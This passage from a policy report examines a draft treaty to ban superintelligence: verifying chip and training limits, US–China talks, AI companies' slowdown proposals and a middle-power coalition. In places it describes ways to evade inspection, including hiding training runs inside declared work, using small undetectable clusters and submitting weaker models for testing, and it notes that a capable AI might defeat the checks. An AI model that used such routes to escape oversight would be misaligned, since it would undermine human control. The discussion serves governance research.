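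A developer that reached the limit would still be far from building superintelligence. The same 1,000 chips would need nearly four months to perform ten times as many operations and more than three years to perform a hundred times as many. The limit is deliberately low, so inspectors could discover a breach late and still have time to stop something worse. How much time they would have depends on how quickly training methods improve.

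### Better algorithms

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the 16-chip rule would have to drop to about five chips after one year and two chips after two years to provide the same protection. After three years even a single H100 would be too powerful to leave unmonitored, and eventually so would ordinary home computers. The draft's figures are already a year old, so a developer who obeyed its main limit today could probably build a better model than the drafters intended to allow.

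Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of normal progress. If the technical body learned of a discovery like that, it could tighten the limits immediately, but the council would have to confirm the change within 30 days.

The drafters would ban the research as well. They say they are "not excited" about this, but see no other way to stop the limits from becoming obsolete. Scher guesses that making the research illegal would reduce the total effort to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, since most scientists obey the law and investors would leave. If progress slowed in proportion, a decade under the treaty would bring at most as much progress as one year does now. He calls the estimate speculative, and it might be badly wrong if a few people made one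 large discovery or if AI systems took over the research.

### Chips that nobody can find

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as the limits came down, the search for hidden chips would be the first part of the system to fail. Satellites can reliably spot data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for around 10,000 H100s. The chips in the 1,000-chip example would use about 0.7 megawatts, so the building holding them might look ordinary from above.

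Public records leave many chips unaccounted for. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from Epoch AI, which estimated that the world has 20.2 million advanced AI chips. Epoch linked 15.7 million to their owners but traced only 15% of the total to specific buildings. It was looking for large sites and had no power to demand documents, so governments should do much better. But hundreds of thousands of chips, and possibly millions, have no known owner. Scher and colleagues think that smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Even at the lower figure, a government could build the hidden cluster in the example with 1% of the smuggled chips.

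The drafters reject tracking only new chips, although it would be much easier, because the danger depends on how many chips go unmonitored, however many others inspectors can see. Asking owners to come forward voluntarily would not work either, since the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding some chips. The drafters propose finding chips by combining sales records, electricity data, interviews with technicians and rewards for informants. They also argue for starting soon, before governments build secret sites.

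Hidden chips would become a little less of a problem the longer a treaty was in force. AI chips usually last only a few years, so a hidden stock would shrink if its owner could not replace them. Koopmanschap and Barten say that if inspectors can track every new chip, the search for old ones matters mainly at the beginning. Koopmanschap helped to write one of the eight proposals they compare, but their findings on hidden chips are not favourable to any of the eight.

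### Improvements after training

Developers can make a finished model more capable by training it further or by giving it more computing time for each answer. The draft's limit of 10²³ operations on further training is meant to address the first method, but the chip rule is poorly suited to enforcing it. A cluster of exactly 16 H100s would not have to be declared, and it could exceed this limit in 73 days, compared with two years for the main limit. Unless the technical body lowered the chip limit, inspectors would have to rely on informants to discover such a cluster.

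Uses of a model that don't change it are even harder to control. The draft allows new ways of prompting a model, but the technical body would watch for any that made old models much more capable. Scher and colleagues say checking whether someone is training a new model is much easier than checking whether an existing one is being used for dangerous work. In August 2025 they thought this was tolerable because existing models did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. That is less reassuring now that Anthropic relies on its Claude models for much more of its research. If today's models can help to design better ones, inspectors would need to see what people were asking the models to do, and users would have good reasons to object.

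### Research that leaves little trace

A study that Scher cites found that half of the important innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 came from experiments that needed fewer than eight H100 chips. That is less than half the number the draft would let anyone own without declaring them. Scher describes clusters of that size as "effectively undetectable".

Many ideas that succeed in a small experiment fail in a large one, so researchers eventually need more chips, which makes their work easier to detect. Few people can improve the best models, probably thousands or tens of thousands. Inspectors could interview them, place auditors in their laboratories and notice when several of them suddenly left for undisclosed jobs.

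Scher lists 28 possible methods of checking a ban on research and puts informants first among those for finding secret projects. Governments could offer them asylum and money. The American financial regulator already gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Some of his other suggestions are less convincing, such as lie detectors, which he acknowledges scientists have not shown to be reliable for screening.

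Watching researchers this closely could also help an authoritarian government. Scher and colleagues accept that a state could abuse the powers in their treaty, but argue that superintelligence would be worse for freedom because it might leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built. Readers who doubt that superintelligence is coming soon will find this a poor reason to monitor scientists.

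### Keeping secrets during inspections

An inspector who can see everything in a data centre could learn how a company trains its models, read its customers' private data or find out what the armed forces use AI for. The draft therefore forbids inspectors to remove data or storage devices from training sites. Military sites could have fewer foreign visitors and more automatic monitoring. These rules would make the treaty easier to accept, but they would also make military sites attractive places to cheat.

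Engineers are trying to reduce this conflict by measuring what chips do without reading the data on them. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements of the electric current supplied to an Nvidia H200 chip. The recordings include training hidden within a job declared as ordinary use, which inspectors would need to catch. The work is useful, but a test on one chip does not show that the method would work in a hostile government's data centre with 10,000 of them.

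*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would sit on the connection between a data centre and the outside world. It would record the traffic in a way both sides could trust, so that inspectors could later check it against what the operator had declared. The design is only an outline so far.

### Which methods are ready

Researchers outside MIRI are cautiously positive about checking data centres. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) found that states could check some agreements with existing hardware. According to the report, they could check rules for AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Whether they could check detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons is much more doubtful, because of the political obstacles.

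In the RAND-led report *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) examined six layers of checks and concluded that engineers need to make significant progress before states can be confident that others are complying. The two reports are less independent than they look, because Miles Brundage worked on both and Aaron Scher, who led the MIRI draft, contributed to the Oxford one.

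| Method | How ready it is |
|---|---|
| Satellite images and electricity records | Available now, but reliable only for large sites |
| Sales records and compulsory declarations | Governments could start now if they had the legal powers |
| Inspectors, cameras and seals | Nuclear inspectors already use more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals |
| Switching chips off | Works now, but everyone loses the use of the chips |
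| Measuring power or network traffic to identify training | Early tests and designs |
| Security built into chips | Two to five years to develop, then one or two more to fit it to old chips, or about four to replace them |
| AI tools that check code for banned research | Similar tools look for bugs, but nobody has shown that they would resist a determined cheat |
| Tests of what a model can do | In use, but behind the best models |

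Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could control declared sites even if the cleverer methods failed, mainly because the chips could be switched off instead. They assessed only technical feasibility, though, and a treaty that shut down millions of chips would anger the people who relied on them. Better methods would let people keep using existing AI, which should make governments more willing to sign.

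Waiting for those better methods is also risky. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), an earlier MIRI report, warns that it may be very difficult to build checks that a highly capable AI system could not defeat. If AI improves faster than monitoring equipment, a treaty that governments could check today might be impossible to check by the time the equipment is ready.

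Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist. They think neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough in 2025 to accept it. They suggest starting with emergency hotlines and limited declarations about chips, then adding advance notice of large training runs, and only later binding limits. The early steps would be useful even if the later ones never followed, because the two governments would learn how much they could see of each other's work.

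### What Britain could supply

Britain would not sit on the draft's executive council at first, and it has so few chips that its own compliance would not reassure anyone much. It could still help make the checks work.

Britain's most obvious contribution is AISI's skill in testing models. Under the draft, the technical body would test models trained within the limits to check whether those limits were still low enough. AISI already does similar tests, and few other governments have as much experience. But MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its work on verification says that AI is still improving faster than evaluators' ability to test it. The summary also discusses the danger that a developer might submit a weaker model than the one it uses. AISI could work on ways to detect that substitution, which would also make its current voluntary tests more trustworthy.

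The government could also try out inspections at home. It might declare all the chips in a publicly funded computing centre, invite foreign inspectors and ask them to work out which jobs were training runs. The trial would be most useful if a separate British team tried to cheat, by hiding a training run inside ordinary work or keeping a few dozen chips in another building. Ministers could then publish how often the inspectors caught the cheating, what the inspections cost and which secrets leaked. None of this requires a ban on superintelligence, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative expects early research of this kind to make later agreements cheaper and less of a threat to security.

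A trial at Google DeepMind would be harder to arrange but more informative, because it could test whether auditors can recognise banned research without learning the company's best ideas. The records that the Sobel bill requires from chip suppliers would help with some of this. But before Britain could join a treaty like MIRI's, Parliament would also have to limit training operations and give inspectors a clear right to enter military sites.

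Britain's intelligence agencies could help look for hidden data centres, smuggled chips and groups of researchers who had dropped out of sight. The American government would trust their findings more than the Chinese government would, because Britain belongs to the Five Eyes alliance and China would have good reason to suspect it of working for the American side. Evidence that Chinese experts could check themselves, such as satellite images and electricity records, would be more useful in a dispute than a secret British report.

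## Whether the United States and China would agree

Inspections would be useful only if the United States and China accepted meaningful limits. Neither government has offered to stop work on superintelligence. In November 2026, however, Trump said that he and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, would agree some rules, which he had seemed to rule out two months earlier.

The "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that Trump's administration announced with Beijing is about AI in general, because the administration now calls all AI "super intelligence". In its own announcement, China called the same talks the AI Dialogue. Neither side has agreed to negotiate about superintelligence in the campaigners' sense.

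### What Trump has rejected and what he has accepted

Global News, citing Politico, reports that Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the United States "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control AI". His domestic policy is similar. His Executive Order 14409 rules out requiring developers to get a licence before they release a new model, though it includes some national security measures, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. The accord that AI companies signed at the White House on 29 September is voluntary and not legally binding.

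At a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen in November, Trump again opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. But on 20 November, back in Washington, he told reporters that the technology "may be too super" and that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) points out that he did not explain what the guardrails would be or when the two governments would negotiate them.

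These statements are less contradictory than they look. Trump objects to international schemes that would bind the United States along with everyone else, but he seems willing to make a deal directly with Xi. He may have been more receptive because a run of technology failures had just led him to replace the White House's cyber director. Frudd's *Bessent* (2026) quotes him as open to "reasonable" regulation, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". A ban on superintelligence would probably fail that test, since investors have put so much money into companies trying to build it.

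Trump also told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins". His Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who leads the talks with China, said that the United States "must stay ahead" and that its laboratories were the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. On 16 November the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' ability to rent advanced chips in other countries' data centres.

American decisions on chip exports are less consistent than the speeches suggest. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2026 the same department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 American AI chips to Chinese buyers, including companies the Pentagon now lists as linked to China's military. None of those chips had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since stopped sending its H200 chips to China. But a government that thought the race would decide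 everything would probably not have approved the sales. The administration appears to want both to win the race and to earn export revenue, and it has not yet had to choose between those goals and safety.

### The American bill for a ban

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator, and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, unveiled their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. Sanders introduced the Senate version, S. 5493, that day, and Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day, according to The Standard.

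Sources describe the bill's definition of superintelligence differently. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines it as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. The Standard describes the House bill as covering systems that surpass human abilities across most fields. The first definition might already include today's models, which arguably match people at a fairly broad range of tasks. Both versions also cover any system capable of disempowering humanity, even if it doesn't meet the intelligence threshold.

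The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI, which it generally defines as any system trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, ten times the main limit in MIRI's draft treaty. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy one that was not already public. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written its safety rules, so a president hostile to the law would prolong the pause by neglecting the department.

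People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The bill would make it American policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence and to use tools such as export controls to prevent other countries from building it. As with the Sobel bill, the domestic rules would apply even if no international agreement were reached.

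Sanders compares the pause in his bill to the nuclear treaty that Ronald Reagan negotiated with Mikhail Gorbachev, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. But the pause would begin with Americans alone, whereas Reagan and Gorbachev gave up missiles together. Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind publicly support the bill, even though they would lose their current work if it passed. It was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress and has not left committee.

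### What a Democratic Congress could change

That Congress is about to end. In the 3 November elections, the Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House of Representatives to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of the 100 seats in the Senate. Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres strongly influenced their vote. Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the bill's original supporters, wants the party to make a pause and a ban its top priority from the first day of the new Congress.

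The numbers make this very difficult while Trump opposes it.

| What Democrats might try | Votes needed if everyone votes | Republicans they would need |
|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill in the House | 218 | None |
| End a filibuster in the Senate | 60 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | About 30 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 11 |
| Approve a treaty in the Senate | 67 | 11 |

Another obstacle is that only the president can negotiate a treaty and submit it to the Senate. Congress could declare that the United States should seek a ban, but it could not make Trump do so with any conviction, and he remains in office until January 2029. The Sanders and Casar bill will also lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

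The Democrats' results do not amount to 259 votes for a ban, since the party's more active proposals are narrower. Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, is reworking the FRONTIER Act to expand incident reporting and require audits when AI systems help to build new models. An incoming committee chair does not need the president's signature to force executives to testify or to obtain documents about accidents. Such inquiries might be the new majority's most useful contribution, since so much of what governments know about automated AI research comes from the companies themselves.

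Congress can also attach measures to laws that a president is reluctant to block. In December 2020 Trump vetoed the annual defence bill, and Congress overrode him with Republican votes. Leaders of both parties now support adding chip restrictions to this year's defence bill, and one proposal would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. Such restrictions have a much better chance of becoming law than a pause does. They might slow Chinese laboratories, but Beijing would see them as an attempt to win the race. China's foreign and commerce ministries have already objected to the rule of 16 November.

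US states could act sooner than Congress. Democrats will hold 30 of the 50 governorships and have full control of six more state governments than before. State laws could require developers to undergo audits or file reports, though no state can make a treaty with China.

### What China says it wants

Xi speaks about AI much as Burnham does. When he met Trump on 19 November, he said the two countries should work together against AI's safety risks and always keep it under human control, according to the state-run Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasted this with Trump's warning that regulation could hamper innovation.

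Beijing also wants a wider forum than Trump does. Asked in September whether talks with Washington would be enough to govern AI, a foreign ministry spokesman said the UN should be the main channel, but that China would also keep talking to the United States, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). China News Service reported that on 16 November a colleague, responding to an American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains, called AI the common wealth of humanity and objected to closed and exclusive circles.

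None of this commits China to slowing down. When American executives called for a slower pace in September, Washington and Beijing both declined, according to Parekh (2026) in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*. The Chinese foreign ministry has since continued to call for countries to promote AI's development and governance together. An authoritarian government can also easily endorse "human control", because the phrase does not specify which humans should be in control.

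China's domestic rules are stricter than Britain's or America's in some ways, but they mostly concern what reaches the public. Its 2023 measures on generative AI require security assessments for many services offered to the public, but exempt research that companies do not offer to the public. A Chinese laboratory could therefore train a much more powerful system in private without breaking them. Meanwhile, the State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for more than 90% take-up of AI agents and similar products by 2030.

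China is also trying to free itself from American chips. Bessent said China had ordered few H200s because it was building its own alternatives, and that it was probably many years behind, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If he is right, a freeze now would leave China in second place, which gives Beijing a reason to refuse one. But if Beijing expects to stay behind, it might prefer a freeze to letting the United States pull further ahead. Chinese leaders have not said publicly which view they hold.

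In May 2026, a specialist writing for DigiChina, a forum at Stanford University, thought Beijing had become more worried about AI agents, particularly that American companies would develop powerful hacking tools and deny them to China, leaving Chinese telecoms and transport exposed (*What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*). This worry gives China a reason to accept rules on misuse, cyberattacks and communication in a crisis. But the specialist also expected China to develop its own agents faster, because it sees a chance to leap ahead.

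### What the two governments have agreed

Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the two countries' first dialogue on AI in September, as part of trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Xi's visit to the White House that month, the two governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, in which the White House promised another exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese State Council promised one "in November 2026".

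AI was on the agenda when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that both sides had confirmed the officials' own meeting for 27 November, but it is unclear whether it took place on time.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to use the dialogue to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Sharing methods would not oblige anyone to act on the results, but each government would at least learn what the other considers dangerous.

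After Shenzhen, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in AI's military decisions, and that no major military operation should begin without a person involved. This would go well beyond Joe Biden and Xi's 2024 agreement that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. But VOA found no mention of it in any written statement from the talks. It is also unclear what counts as a major operation, and whether an officer who approves a machine's plan in two seconds is meaningfully involved.

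Both armed forces have strong reasons to test those limits. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's military wants AI to help it decide faster than its enemies. The American defence secretary announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September. The understanding might still prevent an accidental war, but it would let both countries build any AI system they liked.

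### The companies want a slower pace

Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote on 12 September that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (quoted in *Hey Dario*, 2026, from the hostile Washington Free Beacon). The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind agreed within a day, according to Parekh, but Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips, had already dissented. Amodei's second essay, on 30 November, went further by proposing a law. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) describes his five principles, which include risk assessments before each training run, compulsory audits, and outside assessors with the same access as employees.

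The other two principles would slow development directly. One is a waiting period during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve the next one. Anthropic already waits 14 days, with exceptions for safety work, and Amodei wants the law to require about 60 to 90. The other would forbid training or deploying models beyond capability levels set by a regulator, unless the developer had suitable safeguards.

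The waiting period would matter most if AI systems began to build their successors quickly. Suppose each model has to help build the next, and nobody can start until the wait is over.

| Time to build each model | Models a year with no wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 90 days | 4.1 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| 30 days | 12.2 | 8.3 | 3.0 |

At today's slower pace, the rule would be a moderate nuisance. If a laboratory could produce a new model every month, the rule would cut the number of new models by three-quarters. The real effect would be smaller, because developers could keep working with older models during the wait, but the rule is well designed to slow the development AISI fears most.

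A 90-day wait for each new model would not be a ban, since each model could still be stronger than the last, but it raises the same question about China. *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026), a hostile account of Amodei's essay, reports him as saying that American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If only American companies had to wait, and Chinese laboratories kept up their speed, that lead would disappear after two to four models. Leavy made the political version of this objection in September in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (2026).

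OpenAI's proposal looks more like a limit on superintelligence itself. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, a fuller Chinese version of the same article, reports that Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, want to cap how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Developers could raise the cap in stages, after showing at each stage that their safeguards worked. The company said it would rather give up superintelligence than build it and lose human control. The proposal resembles the conditional prohibition in the Statement on Superintelligence, except that the developers themselves might judge whether they had met the conditions. OpenAI did not say what governments should do or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

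Its proposed measure of intelligence, perplexity, is also unreliable. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, with a lower score meaning better prediction. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that laboratories calculate it differently, so their scores are hard to compare. A model could also become more dangerous without predicting text any better, if its developer taught it to use tools.

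| Proposal | What it would stop | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar | Superintelligence, permanently, and advanced training until rules exist | A new federal department |
| Amodei | Using a new model to build the next one too soon, and passing capability limits without safeguards | A regulator under federal law |
| Altman and Brockman | Moving up a level of superintelligence without proven safeguards | Not specified |
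| Trump and Xi, according to Bessent | Major military action without a human involved | The two governments |

The companies may have selfish reasons too. Large developers can afford compliance costs that would ruin a new competitor, and each new model costs much more than the last, so a slower pace could help their finances. Anthropic's shares rose 16% on the day it disclosed its delay. Other news may explain some of the rise, but investors clearly did not panic. But a company that only wanted to look responsible could have asked for something vaguer than a regulator that could block its products.

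AI companies need government help to slow down together. If they agreed on their own to delay their products, a court might treat them as a cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. A law allowing one would solve this problem, but Trump could veto it.

### Is fear making limits negotiable?

The American and Chinese governments may be unwilling to stop developing superintelligence while they think they can win, and agree only to rules that barely restrict them. Or they may have begun to fear losing control of AI and be starting with the easiest steps. The evidence so far fits both accounts.

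Everything the United States and China have agreed to is consistent with the first account, because both could maintain an incident channel, share testing methods and require human approval of major attacks while still racing as fast as possible. Their spending and chip policies also suggest that they still care a great deal about which of them is ahead.

Arms control has started with emergency communication before. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline in June 1963, a few months after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests that August. They did not limit their long-range missiles until 1972. Even a government that wanted to limit AI would probably begin by making sure it could contact its rival in an emergency, but nine years might be far too long to wait for the limits themselves.

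Whether they would agree also depends on what each side fears. Bessent is worried about attacks using Chinese models, and the DigiChina specialist thinks that China is worried about attacks using American ones. An obvious response to either fear is to build a better AI system of one's own. Fear of losing control of AI, however, gives a state a reason to restrain itself as well as its rival. Xi and Bessent both talk about human control, but neither has accepted a slower pace for its sake. In the model of two racing states, much depends on whether they believe the danger is large.

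On balance, the first account describes current policy better. Neither government would sign a treaty banning superintelligence now, and Trump would probably object to any treaty, however it defined superintelligence. A narrower limit has a better chance. If both sides mean what they say about human control, they could start with a rule that no AI system may design its successor unless people approve the important decisions. Agreeing to that would be much stronger evidence of fear than anything they have done so far, because it could slow their AI development.

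A domestic shock could change American policy sooner than an argument from abroad. After Shenzhen, Wu Xinbo, an international relations scholar at Fudan University, told the Global Times that the midterms had not altered Trump's basic approach to China. An AI accident that harmed Americans might alter it, though it could equally convince Trump that the United States needed stronger systems to defend itself.

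### What a British position could add

Britain has occasionally influenced American policy on dangerous technology. Harold Macmillan pressed American presidents for years to seek a nuclear test ban, and in April 1963 he and John F. Kennedy wrote jointly to the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev to revive the talks that led to that summer's treaty. Margaret Thatcher met Mikhail Gorbachev in December 1984, three months before he took power, and told Ronald Reagan that Gorbachev was a man they could do business with. In both cases the president already had some interest in a deal. Britain also had a seat at the test-ban negotiations because it had nuclear weapons, and its AI industry would not secure it a similar place in talks on superintelligence.

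There is less evidence that Britain can influence China. The best example is the AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, to which Britain invited China despite objections at home. China and the United States both signed a non-binding declaration there that AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, but neither slowed its AI development afterwards. In 2025 China signed the Paris declaration that Britain had rejected.

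These cases suggest that Britain does best as a go-between when the larger powers already want to talk. The American and Chinese governments now have a dialogue, but it has very little content. AISI's experience is directly relevant to the testing methods that Bessent wants to exchange, and Burnham's officials could propose a precise meaning for "human control" while the phrase is still vague enough for everybody to accept. They could offer this experience and the definition to Beijing and Washington without announcing a ban.

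A public call for prohibition would probably do little to persuade Trump, who could easily call it a globalist scheme. It might help his opponents in Congress more. Ansari and Sanders could point to an allied government that agreed with them, and new committee chairs could invite AISI's directors to give evidence. But the usual American objection to a ban is that China would keep developing superintelligence, and a promise from Britain would not answer that objection.

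China might listen to a British proposal if Britain made it through the UN or included China from the start. It would be much more suspicious of a proposal that Britain had first agreed with its intelligence allies. The Sobel bill requires talks with the Five Eyes, the kind of exclusive group that the Chinese foreign ministry complains about. MPs could improve the bill by requiring talks with China too.

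The fear of losing American investment may also be a weaker reason for Britain's silence than it was. On 20 November Trump said he would not allow American companies to build data centres outside the United States. He often announces policies that never take effect, but if he enforced this one, Britain could lose its American data centre projects whether or not it offended him.

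## Whether a coalition or the G20 could start without the leaders

The United States and China would not sign a ban now, but Britain could begin with other countries. It could join a coalition of middle powers (states with influence but without the means to lead AI development) that would ban superintelligence at home and press all other states to follow. Or it could use its year as chair of the G20 to get a weaker agreement that the United States and China would also accept. The MPs and peers who wrote to Burnham in September asked him to do both. The two plans may conflict, because the coalition would put pressure on countries whose consent Britain would need at the G20.

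### The plan for a coalition

In *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence*, a proposal with links to ControlAI, Amadori and colleagues (2025) describe how such a coalition might work. They argue that a country like Britain can't win the race or talk a superpower out of running it. It can ally itself with a superpower and hope that the winner still respects its sovereignty, which they call the "Vassal's Wager", but it would have almost no say in whether the superpower keeps control of what it builds. They conclude that most middle powers would do better to stop anyone from building superintelligence, and they propose an agreement with four main parts.

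1. Members accept limits and inspections at home, such as those in MIRI's draft treaty.
2. They stop exporting AI hardware and software to non-members, and restrict imports of AI services from them.
3. As an outsider's research becomes more dangerous, members move from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation.
4. In extreme cases, members may treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.

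Coalition members would agree in advance which research triggers which penalty, and they would impose the penalties together. Outsiders would then know what to expect and would find it harder to single out one member for retaliation. Restrictions on trade with outsiders have a precedent in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bars members from selling certain chemicals to non-members.

The agreement would take effect only once its members accounted for at least 20% of both the world's GDP and its population. Until then, no country would have to face the consequences of confronting a superpower.

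### Which governments want a ban

No government appears to have publicly supported a ban on superintelligence. The closest is the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which the leaders of Finland and Norway launched at the United Nations on 21 September 2026. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* lists 20 countries and the European Union as signatories, including Germany, Canada, Australia and the Netherlands. Some reports say 22 countries, probably because 22 leaders signed. The signatories want companies to test models before deployment and let independent experts examine them. They also want UN members to explore an international institution that would set standards and call governments together when AI passes certain levels of ability.

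InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026) reports that the organisers of the 22-country call for international oversight of AI chose not to ask for a slowdown or a pause. France, Italy, Poland, Britain, the United States and China still did not sign. A government that won't ask American companies to slow down is far from ready to place an embargo on them.

A new inspectorate has wider support. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, would personally like one modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Ed Davey, the leader of the Liberal Democrats, wants the same, as well as a treaty to pause superintelligent AI, according to Nation.Cymru's *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*. States founded the nuclear agency in 1957, eleven years before the non-proliferation treaty opened for signature, so an inspectorate can come before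 a prohibition.

A generous assumption is that every signatory of the September call and every EU member would join the coalition. It would then have these shares of GDP and population, based on rounded figures.

| Members | World GDP | World population |
|---|---|---|
| EU and the other signatories | 25% | 9% |
| The same, with Britain | 28% | 10% |
| The same, with Britain and India | 32% | 28% |
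| The same, with Britain, Japan, Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria | 36% | 21% |

Rich countries could meet the GDP condition fairly easily, but they have too few people to meet the population condition. In practice the coalition would need India or several other large developing countries. NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda* predicts that India will use the G20 to ask that computing power and AI models remain accessible to poorer countries. A coalition that restricted trade in both would offer India nearly the opposite.

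### What the coalition could withhold

*The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* (Shamir and Khullar, June 2025) described the G7 countries as largely in control of the AI value chain, the sequence of industries from chip-making equipment to finished models. But the G7 includes the United States. The other members have some powerful leverage without it, though most of them depend on America in return.

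| What outsiders need | Who has it | Why it would be hard to withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Machines that print advanced chips | The Netherlands, using German mirrors and lasers | The light source comes from California |
| Advanced chip manufacturing | Taiwan | Taiwan relies on American arms, and its main chipmaker has factories in Arizona |
| Memory for AI chips | South Korea, with one large American maker | South Korea relies on American troops |
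| Chip-making chemicals and equipment | Japan | Japan relies on American troops too |
| Chip designs | Mostly the United States, with Arm in Britain | Arm has a Japanese owner, and its customers already hold licences |
| Customers for AI services | Europe, India, Japan and others | Their own businesses would lose the best models |

Of the countries in the table, only Germany and the Netherlands are named signatories of the September call. The United States is also organising its own group. On 16 November it and nine other countries signed the San Francisco Declaration, which commits them to protect AI technology and supply chains, according to The National's *AI needs more than market forces to keep it safe* (2026). The United Arab Emirates signed both the call and the declaration, so a government can want human control of AI and still choose the American supply chain.

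Energy gives the coalition limited leverage over the leaders. American data centres can run on American gas, and China has its own coal. Canada, Kazakhstan and Australia, which all signed the September call, supply most of the uranium for American reactors. But power companies keep stocks of fuel, and a shortage would affect hospitals as well as data centres.

Under American pressure, the Netherlands has refused since 2019 to let ASML sell its most advanced chip-printing machines to China. This is good evidence that export controls can work against China with America's help, but no evidence that the Dutch could use them against America.

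Even a complete embargo would take time to have an effect, because existing chips would keep working. Suppose American companies would otherwise double their stock of chips every year, but an embargo made it shrink by a fifth each year. If training methods became three times as efficient each year in either case, then after two years the companies could do the equivalent of 36 times today's training without an embargo and nearly 6 times with one, so they would still advance, but much more slowly. The embargo might slow them more than this, because researchers need chips to discover better methods.

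### How Washington and Beijing might retaliate

America would probably retaliate long before an embargo. Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit* reported that Vice-President JD Vance told the Paris summit in February 2025 that America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments tightening their rules on its technology companies. He was talking about ordinary regulation. Trump could respond to a trade restriction with tariffs, or by cutting members off from American models, as his administration did to foreigners for a few weeks in June.

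Britain would be badly exposed if it joined an effort to isolate the United States economically. About a fifth of its exports go there, and its nuclear submarines carry missiles from a stock that the two countries share and maintain in the US state of Georgia. A British government would be very unlikely to join such an effort, and even less likely to claim a right of self-defence against an American data centre. The UN Charter recognises that right when an armed attack occurs, and few lawyers would call a training run an armed attack.

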